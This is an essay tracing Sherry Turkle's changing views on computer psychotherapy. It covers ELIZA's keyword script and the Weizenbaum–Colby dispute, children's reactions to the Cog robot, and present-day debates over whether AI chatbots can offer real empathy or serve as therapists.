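# Sherry Turkle on computer psychotherapy, from ELIZA to AI therapy chatbots

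## ELIZA, the first computer therapists and Turkle's early view, 1966 to 1984

Sherry Turkle is an American sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s. She has often returned to the question of whether a program can, or should, act as a psychotherapist. Computer psychotherapy, now usually called AI therapy, is the treatment of psychological distress through conversation with a program, without a human therapist. Turkle first thought the best-known early program was harmless. She now argues that a program that has not lived a human life has no standing to treat a person. Her critics answer that millions of people who need care cannot get a human therapist.

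MIT's *Sherry Turkle* page lists a joint Harvard doctorate in sociology and personality psychology and a licence to practise as a clinical psychologist. She came to psychoanalysis partly through France. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, Turkle (2004) recalls meeting Jacques Lacan and other Parisian theorists as a student. Her first book, *Psychoanalytic Politics* (1978), was a sociological study of how Freud's ideas took hold in French culture. She regarded her later work on computers as the same project: finding out how ideas leave a technical world and change the way ordinary people think about themselves.

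### Kinds of talk therapy

In talk therapy, a trained person treats distress through conversation, usually in regular sessions. Therapists disagree about why the conversation helps, so the case for a machine therapist depends largely on whose account one accepts.

Psychoanalysis, which Sigmund Freud founded, holds that wishes and conflicts outside a person's awareness shape what the person says and does, and the analyst listens for them. Freud gave the example of a chairman who opened a parliamentary session by declaring it closed, which he took as a sign that the chairman dreaded the meeting. When Turkle taught this example to an MIT class in 1981, a computer science student objected that in a computer, "closed" is just "open" with a minus sign in front, so the chairman's brain had dropped a sign. Turkle describes that class as a turning point for her, because an explanation by mechanism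 had replaced an explanation by meaning. To supply the meaning, a psychoanalytic machine would need some understanding of why a man might not want a meeting to start.

Rogerian or client-centred therapy is named after the American psychologist Carl Rogers. The therapist offers little interpretation or advice and instead reflects the client's statements back, so that the client keeps exploring them. This is easy to imitate on the surface, but Rogers thought the method depended on the therapist's real empathy and acceptance, which a copied sentence pattern does not provide.

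Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and reframe negative thought patterns, largely through structured exercises. Much of this would fit on a worksheet, so a program can deliver a fair amount of it without pretending to be a person. ELIZA, the first famous computer therapist, instead imitated a Rogerian therapist.

### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966 to study conversation in ordinary English. The user typed a sentence at a typewriter connected to a large shared computer and waited for the machine to type a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program ran a script, a separate list of keywords and rules, and contained no psychology itself. The script that made ELIZA famous imitated a Rogerian therapist.

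The program scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords, swapping pronouns as it went, so that "my" became "your" and "me" became "you". Every keyword had a rank, and the program used the highest-ranking one it found. That keyword had templates that cut the sentence into numbered pieces, and each template had several patterns for building a reply from those pieces.

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* includes a sample conversation and the full script, so readers can trace the replies through the rules. The user first types that men are all alike. "Alike" is a keyword of rank 10, and its entry leads to a list of remarks about resemblance. The template for this list matches any sentence, and the first remark is "In what way". The user then complains that men are "always bugging us" about something. "Always" has rank 1, and the first reply stored under it is a request for a specific example.

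The next input is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program reaches the comma without having found a keyword, so it discards "Well". It then finds "my", which has rank 2. The first template under "my" fails because it needs a family word such as "mother" later in the sentence, and "boyfriend" is not on the family list. The next template splits the sentence at "your", which has replaced "my", and its reply pattern prints "your" and everything after it, producing "Your boyfriend made you come here."

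The user then says her boyfriend thinks she is depressed much of the time. The program turns "I'm" into "you are" and passes the text to the rules for "I", one of which looks for "you are" followed by sad, unhappy, depressed or sick. The program prints "I am sorry to hear you are" followed by the word it found, and drops the rest of the sentence. When she types that she is unhappy, the same rule matches again. The program uses its reply patterns in order, so this time she gets the second one, a question about whether coming here will help.

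The cleverest effect comes at the end. Whenever "my" was the top keyword, the program also stored a reworked copy of the sentence. Many lines later, the user types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and the program prints a stored sentence asking whether this has to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The reply reads like a therapist drawing a connection, but the program had only retrieved the sentence from a queue. If nothing was stored, it used stock phrases such as "Please go on".

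Weizenbaum had the program play a therapist because a therapist may act as if ignorant of the world. He pointed out that if you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", you assume there is a purpose behind it, so you supply the understanding yourself. He openly said that one of the program's main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding, and he noted that some people had been very hard to convince that no human was typing. Weizenbaum wrote that "a certain danger lurks there", referring to how easily a program could keep up the illusion.

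### The secretary and the students

Weizenbaum liked to tell a story about his secretary, and the podcast 99% Invisible plays a recording of him telling it. He asked her to try ELIZA and watched over her shoulder. After two or three exchanges, she turned round and asked him to leave the room. He repeatedly saw people tell the program intimate things after very little prompting. In his 1976 book, he wrote that brief exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

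"Delusional" is a strong word for what the secretary did, because someone typing about her private life has good reason to want her employer to stop reading and leave, whatever she believes about the machine. The students and colleagues at MIT are better evidence because they understood the program. Turkle (1984) reports in *The Second Self* that they knew it could not empathise with them but still confided in it and wanted to be alone with it. This readiness to confide in a program, and to treat it as if it understands even while knowing how simple it is, is called the ELIZA effect. False belief about the machine cannot fully explain the effect, since these users had no such belief.

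### Colby's proposal and Weizenbaum's reply

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist whom Weizenbaum had befriended at Stanford, thought such a program could treat people. He had worked at a large, underfunded state mental hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month. In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper appeared, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed that a time-shared computer could treat many patients where therapists were scarce. Time-sharing let one machine serve many terminals at once, while each user had the impression of being alone with it. The proposal depended on this ability, which no human therapist has. Turkle's critics still argue for computer therapy on the grounds that therapists are scarce.

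Colby's group wrote its own software to help patients, who could type whatever they liked. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA to demonstrate text manipulation, and nobody tested it in a clinic. In 1967 Colby answered the charge that machine therapy was inhuman by arguing that herding thousands of patients into hospitals was what dehumanised them, and that computers might help to undo the damage. In an interview that 99% Invisible replays, he responded to therapists who insisted on the presence of a live, warm human body, "that's an opinion, that's not a fact". Others took up the idea of automated therapy, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1975 imagined a network of therapy terminals rather like phone booths.

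Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. This left open how much a therapist needs, and whether a program might some day have enough. But by 1976, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he had concluded that therapy required human understanding and that people should not hand it to a machine.

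Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, reports that Weizenbaum thought the students' relationships with ELIZA immoral. He believed a patient should confide in a listener who understands, and ELIZA neither understood people's stories nor cared about them. Any trust it won was therefore won by a trick. In his book, he made this objection part of a wider attack on treating human thought as calculation. His example of what a computer cannot understand was the wordless glance a mother and father share over their sleeping child.

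Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, recalls on 99% Invisible that Weizenbaum attacked Colby at professional meetings, called Colby's work wicked and said he deserved to be punished for it.

Weizenbaum's demand for a listener who understands and cares is harder to answer than his complaint about trickery. The complaint has force against a program that passes for human, but much less against one whose users have read the code. The demand applies even if nobody is fooled. Colby claimed that patients who were getting almost nothing might improve. A trial could in principle have tested that, but even a good result would not have satisfied Weizenbaum, who objected to the kind of relationship the patient would be in. Colby only had to show that patients could get better without a program that understood them, and in 1966 he had proposed this but not proved it.

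### Turkle's first position

Turkle was teaching courses on computers and society with Weizenbaum at MIT when his book came out in 1976. She did not share his alarm. By her 2007 account, ELIZA seemed to her "no more threatening than an interactive diary". The program was so simple, and its workings so easy to see, that users could recognise the gulf between it and a person. They crossed the gulf knowingly, deciding to talk to the program as if it were a person. Nobody thinks a diary understands its owner, and people have confided in diaries for centuries without harm. (In the same paper Turkle concedes that she may have underestimated the connection people felt.)

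The diary comparison is a recollection from thirty years later, but it fits Turkle's writing from the period. *Computer as Rorschach* (Turkle, 1980) likens the computer to a Rorschach inkblot, since a person's answers in the inkblot test reveal more about the person than about the ink. When she asked students about ELIZA, many said they felt "let down" once the program became predictable. After they had worked out which inputs produced which responses, confiding in it bored them. Their attachment faded as they saw how the program worked, which is reassuring about the risk of dependence, but less so for programs whose workings users never see.

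The general public was warier than the students. In the same essay, Turkle reports that when she raised the possibility of computers as psychotherapists, judges or physicians, many people reacted more strongly than they expected. Some said that such machines could not exist, then added that they should not be allowed.

*The Second Self*, based on six years of interviews and observation, complicates the comparison of ELIZA to a diary. (The book places ELIZA in the early 1970s, several years too late.) Some users tried to expose the program as a mere machine. This was easy to do. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on digital media, shows that if a user typed that ELIZA would repeat the sentence as a question, it did. But Turkle found that many more users protected the illusion once they learned how it worked. They avoided remarks that produced nonsense and phrased their own lines to draw lifelike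 answers.

These users did see the difference between the program and a person, as Turkle's early view requires, because they had to know the program's flaws to steer around them. But unlike people writing in a diary, they had to avoid exposing those flaws, because they wanted a response, or something that would pass for one. They were willing to shape both sides of the conversation to get it. Turkle compared them with Lucy, a lonely five-year-old who had no friends in her day-care group and talked into the loudspeaker of a spelling toy as though it were an ear. She thought children were just more open about wanting to bring their machines to life.

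In 2007 Turkle wrote that the students' trust in ELIZA, which could not understand them, reflected "their lack of trust in the people who would understand". A person who understands a secret can also judge it, remember it or repeat it. This interpretation is plausible, and it would explain why knowing about the code did not put users off, since they would have wanted a listener that understood nothing. But students who enjoyed the game of keeping ELIZA lifelike, or who found it easier to think while typing, would have behaved in much the same way without distrusting anyone.

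*The Second Self* is more guarded than Weizenbaum about what separates people from machines. Turkle warns that anyone who bases human uniqueness on what computers cannot do could be proved wrong by the next clever engineer. She finds the human life cycle a more lasting basis. She writes that a being with no mother, no vulnerable childhood, no sexuality and no death to anticipate is "alien". She presents this as most people's view and calls such reactions romantic, but by the middle of the passage she has switched from "most people" to "we".

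## How people came to accept a machine therapist, and why Turkle turned against it, 1990 to 2016

In the late 1970s, people who disliked the idea of a computer psychotherapist would tell Turkle, "But it never had a mother!" By the end of the 1990s they were more likely to say "Show me the demo", as she put it in an interview with Ochert (1999), *Taking things at interface value*. The earlier objection ruled out every program, however good. Asking for a demo falls short of approval, but it means judging a program by how well it performs, as Colby had wanted to do since 1966.

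Turkle attributed much of the change to the way computers looked. Users in the early 1980s typed commands and could, with some effort, follow what the machine did with them. The Macintosh and Windows hid the workings behind icons and dialogue boxes, and people got used to taking a program "at interface value", judging it by how it behaved on the screen. In her 2004 essay on psychoanalysis, Turkle added psychiatric drugs as a cause. She argued that once Prozac has led someone to think of the mind as a biochemical machine, it is a small step to think of the mind as a computer.

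Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on Turkle's interpretation of several hundred interviews. She did not ask comparable samples the same question twenty years apart, so the interviews cannot show how many people changed their minds. Professionals' views seem to have changed less than the public's. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that many psychologists did not endorse self-help software.

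In 1990 Colby brought out a program for depression. *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, a later psychiatric paper, describes it as written lessons about the illness and a module that simulated a dialogue between therapist and patient. Colby had moved from the open-ended typing of his 1960s software to cognitive therapy.

### The ventilation model

While researching *Life on the Screen* (1995), Turkle asked people why a computer might make a good therapist. Many relied on what she called the ventilation model of psychotherapy, the view that therapy helps by giving people a safe place to air problems, express anger and admit fears. Elon University's database of predictions reproduces the passage from the book that contains this definition.

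If that is what therapy does, a machine is an obvious candidate. The therapist's main job is then to be safe to talk to, and a program cannot be shocked or bored. It can leak what people tell it, but few people worried about that in 1995. Its failure to understand hardly matters, because the talking itself is what helps. Some of the people Turkle met also had a low opinion of human therapists. In her 2007 paper on authenticity, she quotes an MIT administrator: "When you go to a psychoanalyst, well, you're already going to a robot."

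Turkle's answer drew on MUDs, text-based online worlds where players invented characters and talked to one another through them. Players could say whatever they liked to real people there, but after watching them she concluded that "therapy has to be more than a safe place to 'ventilate.'" Some players did benefit, and Kirkus Reviews found her convincing when she argued that a few got an effective form of therapy from the game. The 2004 essay explains the difference in psychoanalytic terms. Some people used the online world to "act out" their conflicts, repeating them in a new setting, while others managed to "work through" them.

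Her example of working through is a 34-year-old industrial designer she calls Case. He was mild-mannered like his father and felt helpless in any confrontation. He thought an assertive man came across as a bastard but an assertive woman seemed modern. Online he played forceful women, and he told Turkle that this had made him more comfortable with confrontation as a man, at home and at work.

The example supports Turkle's claim that venting is not enough, but it counts against the conclusion that the missing part has to come from a therapist. Case had no therapist in the story, only a setting in which to experiment and the habit of thinking about what he did there, and a program might encourage that too. The argument about venting also does little to discredit Colby's software, which set out to teach depressed people about their condition and so offered more than a chance to vent. Turkle had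 refuted the reason her interviewees usually gave for machine therapy, but there were better reasons. Her concerns were also about to change because of a different kind of machine.

### Machines that ask for care

Turkle's name for these machines is relational artifacts, by which she means machines designed to present themselves as having feelings and needs and as ready for a relationship. The first to sell widely in America was the Tamagotchi, a toy fad of 1997. It was a virtual creature on a tiny screen inside a plastic egg, and its owner had to feed it, clean it and amuse it or it would expire. The Furby, a furry talking toy, followed in 1998. It started out speaking "Furbish" and gradually switched to English, so that children believed they had taught it. (It learned English whatever language the child spoke to it.)

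Until then Turkle had compared the computer to a Rorschach inkblot. Children project their feelings onto dolls in the same way. In the interview *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle* (Nolan and Turkle, 2012), she describes a girl who feels guilty about breaking her mother's china and puts her Barbie in detention. The girl is projecting her own guilt onto the doll. When a robot cries or says "Hug me!", the child has to respond to the robot's agenda instead. Turkle calls this a move from the psychology of projection to the psychology of engagement.

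The change matters for therapy because projection is useful to a therapist. A child who puts a doll in detention reveals something about herself, but a child who comforts a crying robot may only be doing what the manufacturer intended. The change also matters for attachment, because Turkle found that people come to love what they nurture and that very crude signals will start the process. She calls these signals "Darwinian buttons". When a machine makes eye contact or follows someone's movement across a room, the person responds as if to a creature that cares.

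ELIZA had no eyes and never prompted anyone to look after it. Yet in 2007 Turkle described it as one of the first relational artifacts and wondered whether the students had been pretending at all, or "may just have been happy to talk to a machine". She does not quite say that her relaxed view was right for ELIZA and became outdated when the toys arrived.

### The Cog study

Turkle's early view had relied on the idea that people who can see how a program works will not mistake it for more than it is. In the summer of 2001 she was able to try a similar idea with children. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes how they brought sixty children to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where most of them met one of two humanoid robots. Kismet was an expressive head that babbled. Cog was a metal torso with cameras for eyes, and it could turn towards people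 and copy their arm movements. It could not hear or speak, and one of its arms did not work throughout the study.

Thirty children, aged 5 to 13 by Turkle's later account, took part in the sessions with Cog. Each child had about twenty minutes to play with the robot. Then Brian Scassellati, who had led its development, explained how it worked. He showed the children the computers that ran it and the monitors displaying what its cameras saw, and he let each of them control its movements. Scassellati thought it wrong to let children go home believing that Cog was alive, and the researchers expected his demonstration to change how the children saw it.

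The explanation had "very little visible effect". The children found it interesting and within minutes were competing for Cog's attention again. Blair, who was nine, had said beforehand that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After moving it herself from a computer, she said it felt *more* alive. She also thought losing the use of its arm had probably hurt its feelings.

There were exceptions. According to a footnote, a few children had approached the robots from the start as objects to figure out, and the demonstration strengthened that attitude. Others were friendly to Cog but had reservations. Philip, aged 12, said that a robot "could have a broken eye, but not a heartbreak".

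This is evidence against the idea that an explanation protects the user. These children could see how the robot worked better than almost any ELIZA user could see how ELIZA did, and the inventor was there to answer questions, yet most of them kept treating the robot as a playmate. Turkle and her co-authors compare this to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, since the child may well believe it and still want to play.

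The researchers call the work exploratory and say that it was not an experiment. The families had volunteered for a study about robots, and no comparison group met Cog without the explanation. Children also play wholeheartedly with things they know to be toys, so their going back to the game is weak evidence of what they believed. Blair's interview is better evidence, but she is one child. Each child spent about fifty minutes with a robot, whereas the MIT students who felt let down by ELIZA had used it long enough to find it predictable. Nobody knows how the children would have responded to Cog after a month. The study also did not test whether anyone would confide in a machine about a serious problem.

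If knowing how the machine worked did not weaken users' attachment to it, Turkle could no longer rely on them to look after themselves, so she put more emphasis on what the machine lacks. She wrote in 2007 that the issue in a relationship is "not only what the human feels but what the robot feels". This is close to Weizenbaum's earlier demand for a listener who cares.

### Turkle's account of her change of mind

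In *The Empathy Gap* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2016), Turkle writes that her work was "mainly hopeful" about digital culture until the mid-1990s. She wanted therapists to take an interest in their patients' online lives and to feel that they had a part in developing the technology. *Wired* put her on its cover in 1996 for her work on identity play, just as she was having second thoughts. Colleagues at MIT were starting to develop programs that would stand in for psychotherapists, and she thought such programs could do no more than fool people into feeling understood.

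When *Alone Together* came out in 2011, Turkle told Psychotherapy Networker (*Cyberspaced*, 2011) that her early books had been "very upbeat" and that she had not anticipated some of the problems with treating machines as people. Elsewhere she called the new book one of repentance. When Nolan asked about the word, she admitted that it was "probably on the strong side", since both earlier books had expressed reservations about people getting stuck in simulated worlds. She had not foreseen sociable robotics, which she first came across in 1995 while finishing *Life on the Screen*. The artificial intelligence researchers she had studied until then wanted to make computers clever, while those working on sociable robots wanted to convince people that a machine cared about them. She said the point was "not so much that the machine is smart but that we are vulnerable".

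Turkle also worried about phones. Half of *Alone Together* is about constant connection, and *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015) defends face-to-face talk. She came to see texting and confiding in machines as one problem, because people were using both to avoid conversation.

The New Atlantis' *Friendship Does Not Compute* describes *Alone Together* as partly the story of an "exuberant optimist" who becomes the teller of a cautionary tale. That is fair about Turkle's view of the internet, but her view of machine therapists changed less. Most of the optimism in her 1995 book concerned people talking to other people through invented characters, and she already argued there that the usual case for computer therapy rested on too thin an idea of therapy. She did later stop believing that such programs were harmless.

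### The robotic moment

Turkle was troubled by people's willingness to accept machines as companions and counsellors before any machine could understand them. By the early 2000s she had named the time when this willingness emerged "the robotic moment". Her claim is about this willingness, so better or worse technology does not refute it.

Turkle met a pure case of this view on a panel about Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's iPhone. A social scientist suggested that an improved Siri could soon serve as a psychiatrist. If it could behave like a psychiatrist, he said, it could be one. He was taking the standard behind "Show me the demo" to its conclusion. Turkle was struck that he did not mind Siri "counseling people about their lives without having lived one".

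Much human care would pass that test and no other. In *Alone Together II*, Slee (2012) recalls being shocked in the 1980s that people went to therapists. Paying for something that friends should give out of affection seemed inauthentic to him. He grants that Turkle has heard this kind of objection before. She concedes in her book that we give caring roles to people who may not care, and asks whether it matters if a nurse takes a patient's hand merely out of routine. Her best reply, in the 2007 paper, is that a person who fails to care was at least capable of it, so the patient is disappointed about something real, while a robot never offered anything to hope for. On this view, a patient has a poor relationship with a bored therapist but no relationship with a robot. It is less clear whether this should persuade a patient who has only ever had bored therapists.

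Another of her examples is a high school senior who thought a program would give him better advice on girls and dating than his father, because it would have more "information" and more "cases" to work with. Turkle takes this to show that people have come to think of conversation as a transfer of information. On that view, whoever has more information gives better advice, and an app can provide therapy. She objects that a program may have access to someone's schedule, emails and even pulse without understanding what any of it means to that person.

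Turkle may be reading too much into the boy's wish. NetFamilyNews, discussing an earlier essay in which a high school sophomore expresses a similar wish, questioned whether it showed that he preferred the machine's intelligence to his father's. Teenagers have always had reasons to avoid discussing girls with their fathers, and in the past a book would have served them just as well.

Turkle heard the most appealing case for machines from the mother of a nine-year-old, who said her daughter vented freely to Siri but tended to play the "good girl" with people. "Nonjudgmental, isn't that something that therapists should be but so rarely are?" the mother said. A 74-year-old man in one of Turkle's nursing-home studies had said he would rather talk about his problems with a robot doll than with a person if the doll were a little smarter, because it "wouldn't criticize me".

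This is the ventilation model again, and Turkle answers it more definitely than she did in 1995. Children can imagine that their anger is powerful enough to destroy a parent. When they say the angry thing and see that the parent is still there, they learn that it isn't, and this frees them to feel and express more. A girl who takes her anger to Siri feels relief but doesn't learn that people can withstand it, because Siri was never at risk.

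Turkle here identifies something only a human listener can provide, which the appeal to "more than ventilation" had left vague. But she assumes, without offering evidence, that the girl talks to Siri *instead of* her mother. Saying the hard thing to a phone first might make it easier to say at dinner. The lesson also holds only for parents who can take the anger. A child whose father hits her when she answers back already knows that he can't, and she has good reason to want a listener that cannot retaliate. Turkle's argument would still favour finding her another adult who can hear her anger.

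## Why Turkle says a chatbot cannot be a therapist, 2018 to 2026

Turkle's answer to the mother who liked Siri relied on a parent's ability to take a child's anger and survive it, which a phone lacks. From 2018 she made a broader case against machines in intimate roles. That August, in the New York Times essay *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, she argued that machines have not experienced the course of a human life and that simulated feeling is never feeling. In 2026 she published the book *Artificial Intimacy*, her name for relationships with chatbots that act as friends, lovers or therapists. She still thought the intimacy was false, but by then millions of people were talking to such programs.

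### A demonstration at a college reunion

In June 2024, 55 years after graduating, Turkle gave a talk at her Harvard and Radcliffe reunion. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that speaks aloud in a voice that suggests concern. Turkle showed it to her classmates, most of whom had never seen ChatGPT. She describes the demonstration in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* (Turkle, 2025), the new preface to her 2015 book.

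Turkle told the program on her phone that she was at her reunion and finding it emotionally difficult. Seventy-one members of the class had died in the five years since the last one, and she had not slept the night before. A male voice replied that this was very hard, that she was under a lot of stress and that she should take care of herself. Turkle had been talking to the program for days and thought she was ready for it, but she was taken aback and writes that it is "just too good."

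Turkle spent the rest of the talk arguing that chatbots cannot know us or hear us. Over the next few days, her classmates showed little interest in that argument and wanted her help putting the program on their phones.

### The argument in five premises

Turkle does not number the steps of her argument. She gives a full statement of it in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, where several experts respond to the same questions. Her other recent writing fills in the details. The argument runs roughly as follows:

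1. What heals a patient is the relationship with the therapist and the experience of being heard, and not the cleverest interpretation.
2. Being heard takes a listener who has a body, has lived a human life and has something at stake.
3. Intimacy requires vulnerability, and a program risks nothing.
4. A chatbot can therefore offer only pretend empathy, a performance of concern with no feeling or stake behind it.
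5. Patients who accept the performance come to model understanding on what a machine can provide.

The first four premises support the conclusion that a chatbot cannot be a therapist. The fifth is a prediction of harm, and it could turn out false even if the other four are true.

### Whether being heard is what heals

Turkle grants that a program may know more about a patient than any therapist could, but she denies that this is what patients need. "What is healing is to be heard," she writes in her response for the Academy. At the reunion, ChatGPT gave her sound advice, to rest when under stress, but any adult already knows that. In her view, the advice could have helped only if it had come from someone who meant it.

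Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, disagreed with Turkle when they discussed chatbot therapists in the fall of 2023. He said a chatbot would have at its disposal every paper on anxiety and everything the greatest therapists had said about depression, and asked how one person's knowledge could compete with that of billions. Turkle found this view "stunning". She thinks Schmidt treats conversation as a transfer of information, as the boy who wanted a program's advice on dating did. At a Harvard talk in March 2024, she said that lasting change comes "from the nurturing of a relationship", according to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024).

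Knowledge matters in therapy, but less than Schmidt supposes. Schmidt's argument would be strong if therapists failed mostly because they had not read enough. Some do fail for that reason. A therapist who has never learned the standard treatment for compulsive hand-washing may listen well for years while the patient keeps washing. But patients have long been able to find much of what Schmidt describes in libraries, and few people recover by reading the literature on depression.

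Alison Darcy, founder of the mental health chatbot company Woebot, makes a better objection in the same Academy publication. She says clinicians treat the relationship as one therapeutic factor among many, and as a means to psychological change. They can also measure it. Researchers usually score the working alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks, with a questionnaire called the Working Alliance Inventory. Darcy reports that developers give the same questionnaire to chatbot users. She argues that people who feel understood and respected are more willing to do the demanding exercises that cognitive behavioural therapy requires.

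One item on the bond, as Darcy quotes it, is that the user feels the chatbot cares about them even when they do things it may not approve of. Turkle thinks no chatbot cares about anyone, so to her a user who agrees with this item is mistaken, and a high score shows how convincingly the chatbot imitates caring. Darcy need not deny this, because for her purposes it is enough if the feeling gets the user to complete the exercises.

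Turkle's first premise is therefore too strong as she states it. The relationship may be the main source of benefit in the long, exploratory therapy of the psychoanalytic tradition she comes from, but she gives no reason to think the same is true when someone learns to manage panic attacks from a set of exercises. Her better reply is that, although studies show that time with a chatbot "reduces loneliness", human therapists do not necessarily aim to make patients happier or less lonely. They try, she says, to develop patients' inner capacity for relationship, empathy and resilience. This fairly describes some therapy, but a patient who came because of panic attacks may reasonably want them to stop.

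### Stakes and standing

Turkle says a program lacks both a stake and standing. A listener has a *stake* if it matters to them how things turn out for the speaker. *Standing* is the right to speak on a subject at all. She writes that a program without a body has no stakes, and so has "no standing to talk about fear, love, or loss". The link is similar to one in law, where people can usually sue only over something that affects them.

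She had said much the same during the Covid pandemic, when she tried Replika, a companion chatbot (a program sold as a friend or partner). According to The Attic's *The Woman Who Says 'No' to Screens*, she asked it about loneliness, and it answered, "It's warm and fuzzy." She told the New York Times that the program had no body and was not worried about being intubated. "I need a person," she said. "Find me a person." Replika's answer was absurd, but a better one would not have satisfied her. Unlike everyone else at the reunion, ChatGPT had not lost 71 classmates, and she objected to it even though it said what a kind friend might say.

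In an Atlantic essay on language and learning quoted by MIT News, Deb Roy, another MIT professor, explains more precisely what it means to have no stakes. He writes that legal penalties and damage to reputation tie people's speech to consequences because a speaker is "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what they say. He finds no such agent in a language model. A therapist who gives reckless advice can lose their licence and worry about what they said.

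Turkle's wording combines two requirements, and a person can meet one without the other. The first is a human biography, which includes infancy, growing up, and the fear of illness and death. The second is a stake in the particular patient. A widow discussing grief with a stranger on a bus, for example, has the biography but no stake in the stranger. The biographical requirement is close to the old objection that a computer never had a mother, and Turkle still uses the word "alien" from *The Second Self*. In *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay on the new book, Cooperman (2026) quotes her warning that there are consequences "to being intimate with an alien".

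Nobody expects a therapist to have shared the patient's experience. Therapists in their twenties treat dying patients, and men treat women with postnatal depression. Turkle does not ask for a match, since she lists experiences every adult has had, such as starting out small and dependent. This makes her premise more plausible but also weaker. A young therapist with a dying patient has to understand a loss she hasn't known from those she has, partly by listening and partly by using what she has learned from other patients and books. A language model has a great many such reports to draw on. Turkle can answer that the therapist's understanding starts from something she has felt and the program's does not. That difference is real, but the premise also requires it to affect whether the patient is heard, and Turkle mostly takes this for granted.

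### Who has to be vulnerable

Turkle writes in the Academy publication, "Intimacy without vulnerability is not intimacy at all." In the preface she adds that a machine takes no risk and makes no commitment. When the user turns away, it doesn't care whether they "cook dinner or commit suicide".

The first of these remarks concerns the user, who feels less exposed when typing to a program than when talking to a person. The second concerns the listener, and it is hard to apply to therapy because therapists deliberately keep themselves out of the conversation. A patient tells her therapist about her marriage and learns nothing about his. If intimacy required both people to expose themselves equally, neither a chatbot nor most good therapists would offer it.

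Psychoanalysts do describe a kind of vulnerability in their work. Sarner (2026), in *Chatbot therapy will make you a monster*, quotes the analyst Wilfred Bion, who said that every consulting room ought to contain "two rather frightened people". If they are not both frightened, he said, one wonders why they bother to find out what everyone knows. Bion's analyst fears what the two of them may discover. A therapist may also misjudge a suicidal patient and have to live with it. A program runs neither risk, but these risks are much the same as having a stake in the patient. For therapy, then, the third premise adds little to the second on the listener's side. It applies better to chatbots as friends or lovers, where people do expect vulnerability to be mutual.

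A common reply to Turkle is that people can use a chatbot to rehearse, saying the difficult thing to a program first and to a person later. In an October 2026 Wired interview, excerpted in MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, she said that people bring up "this myth about practice" in every serious interview she does. When someone is "bathing in the warm soup of total acceptance", she said, talking to chatbots becomes the endgame. She may well have seen this happen often, but she met her interviewees while studying attachment to chatbots, so they may include few people who rehearsed once and moved on. Showing whether people go on to talk to a boss or a parent would require evidence of how they behave over the following months.

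### Pretend empathy

Robert Levenson, a psychologist who also contributed to the Academy publication, divides empathy into knowing what another person feels, feeling it too, and acting to help. A program can make a good attempt at knowing what someone feels and can give some kinds of help, such as urging a caller to ring a crisis line. Turkle's definition is more demanding. In the preface she describes empathy as putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there and committing to stay the course. In her view a chatbot does none of this, so she calls what it offers pretend empathy. She also rejects the word "relationship" for what happens between patient and program, because she considers it "one-on-none" rather than one-on-one.

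Levenson also doubts machine therapists, but for different reasons. He tried a promising therapy bot with an animated face, and the sound drifted out of step with its lips. When he told it what was worrying him, it said "Gosh" and fell silent. Engineers can fix those faults, but a better performance would not answer Turkle's objection. The reunion alarmed her because the performance was so good. Her 2024 MIT paper, summarised in GiveCare Wiki's *Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?*, describes developers as trying to pass a Turing test for empathy. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Turkle thinks this standard already gave people too thin an idea of intelligence and will now give them too thin an idea of caring.

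Recent experiments suggest that chatbots do well on such a test. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared written replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of human volunteers and trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. The raters were onlookers judging single replies, so the experiments did not test how patients would feel after months with a listener.

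In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues gave 6,282 participants across nine studies AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, and told some of them that a human had written the reply. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and participants who wanted emotional engagement tended to choose a human.

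The experiments bear on Turkle's prediction that people will come to accept a chatbot's performance of empathy as "empathy enough". The first set of results fits that prediction. The second suggests that people still value the real empathy she says is missing, which supports her view of what they want but gives some reason to doubt that they are forgetting the difference. Neither result tests her claim that the chatbot's empathy is pretence, because a rating of how caring a text sounds cannot show whether anyone cared. She says that whatever test a program passes, it shows only a simulation of care.

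The experiments cannot refute Turkle's claim because it follows from what she means by empathy. For the same reason, the claim alone cannot establish that patients fail to improve. Both points also apply to Weizenbaum's objection to Colby.

Human therapists also perform concern. Tom Slee's objection that people have long paid strangers for concern applies with some force to a therapist who says "that must be very hard" for the sixth time in an afternoon. Turkle had earlier answered that a person who fails to care is at least capable of caring. A distracted classmate at the reunion might have told her to look after herself with no more concern than the phone had, but the classmate could have called the next day to ask whether she had slept. A therapist who never gets beyond the practised phrase has the same capacity, but it makes no difference to the patients, and if they get better anyway,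 the phrase was at least enough to help them improve.

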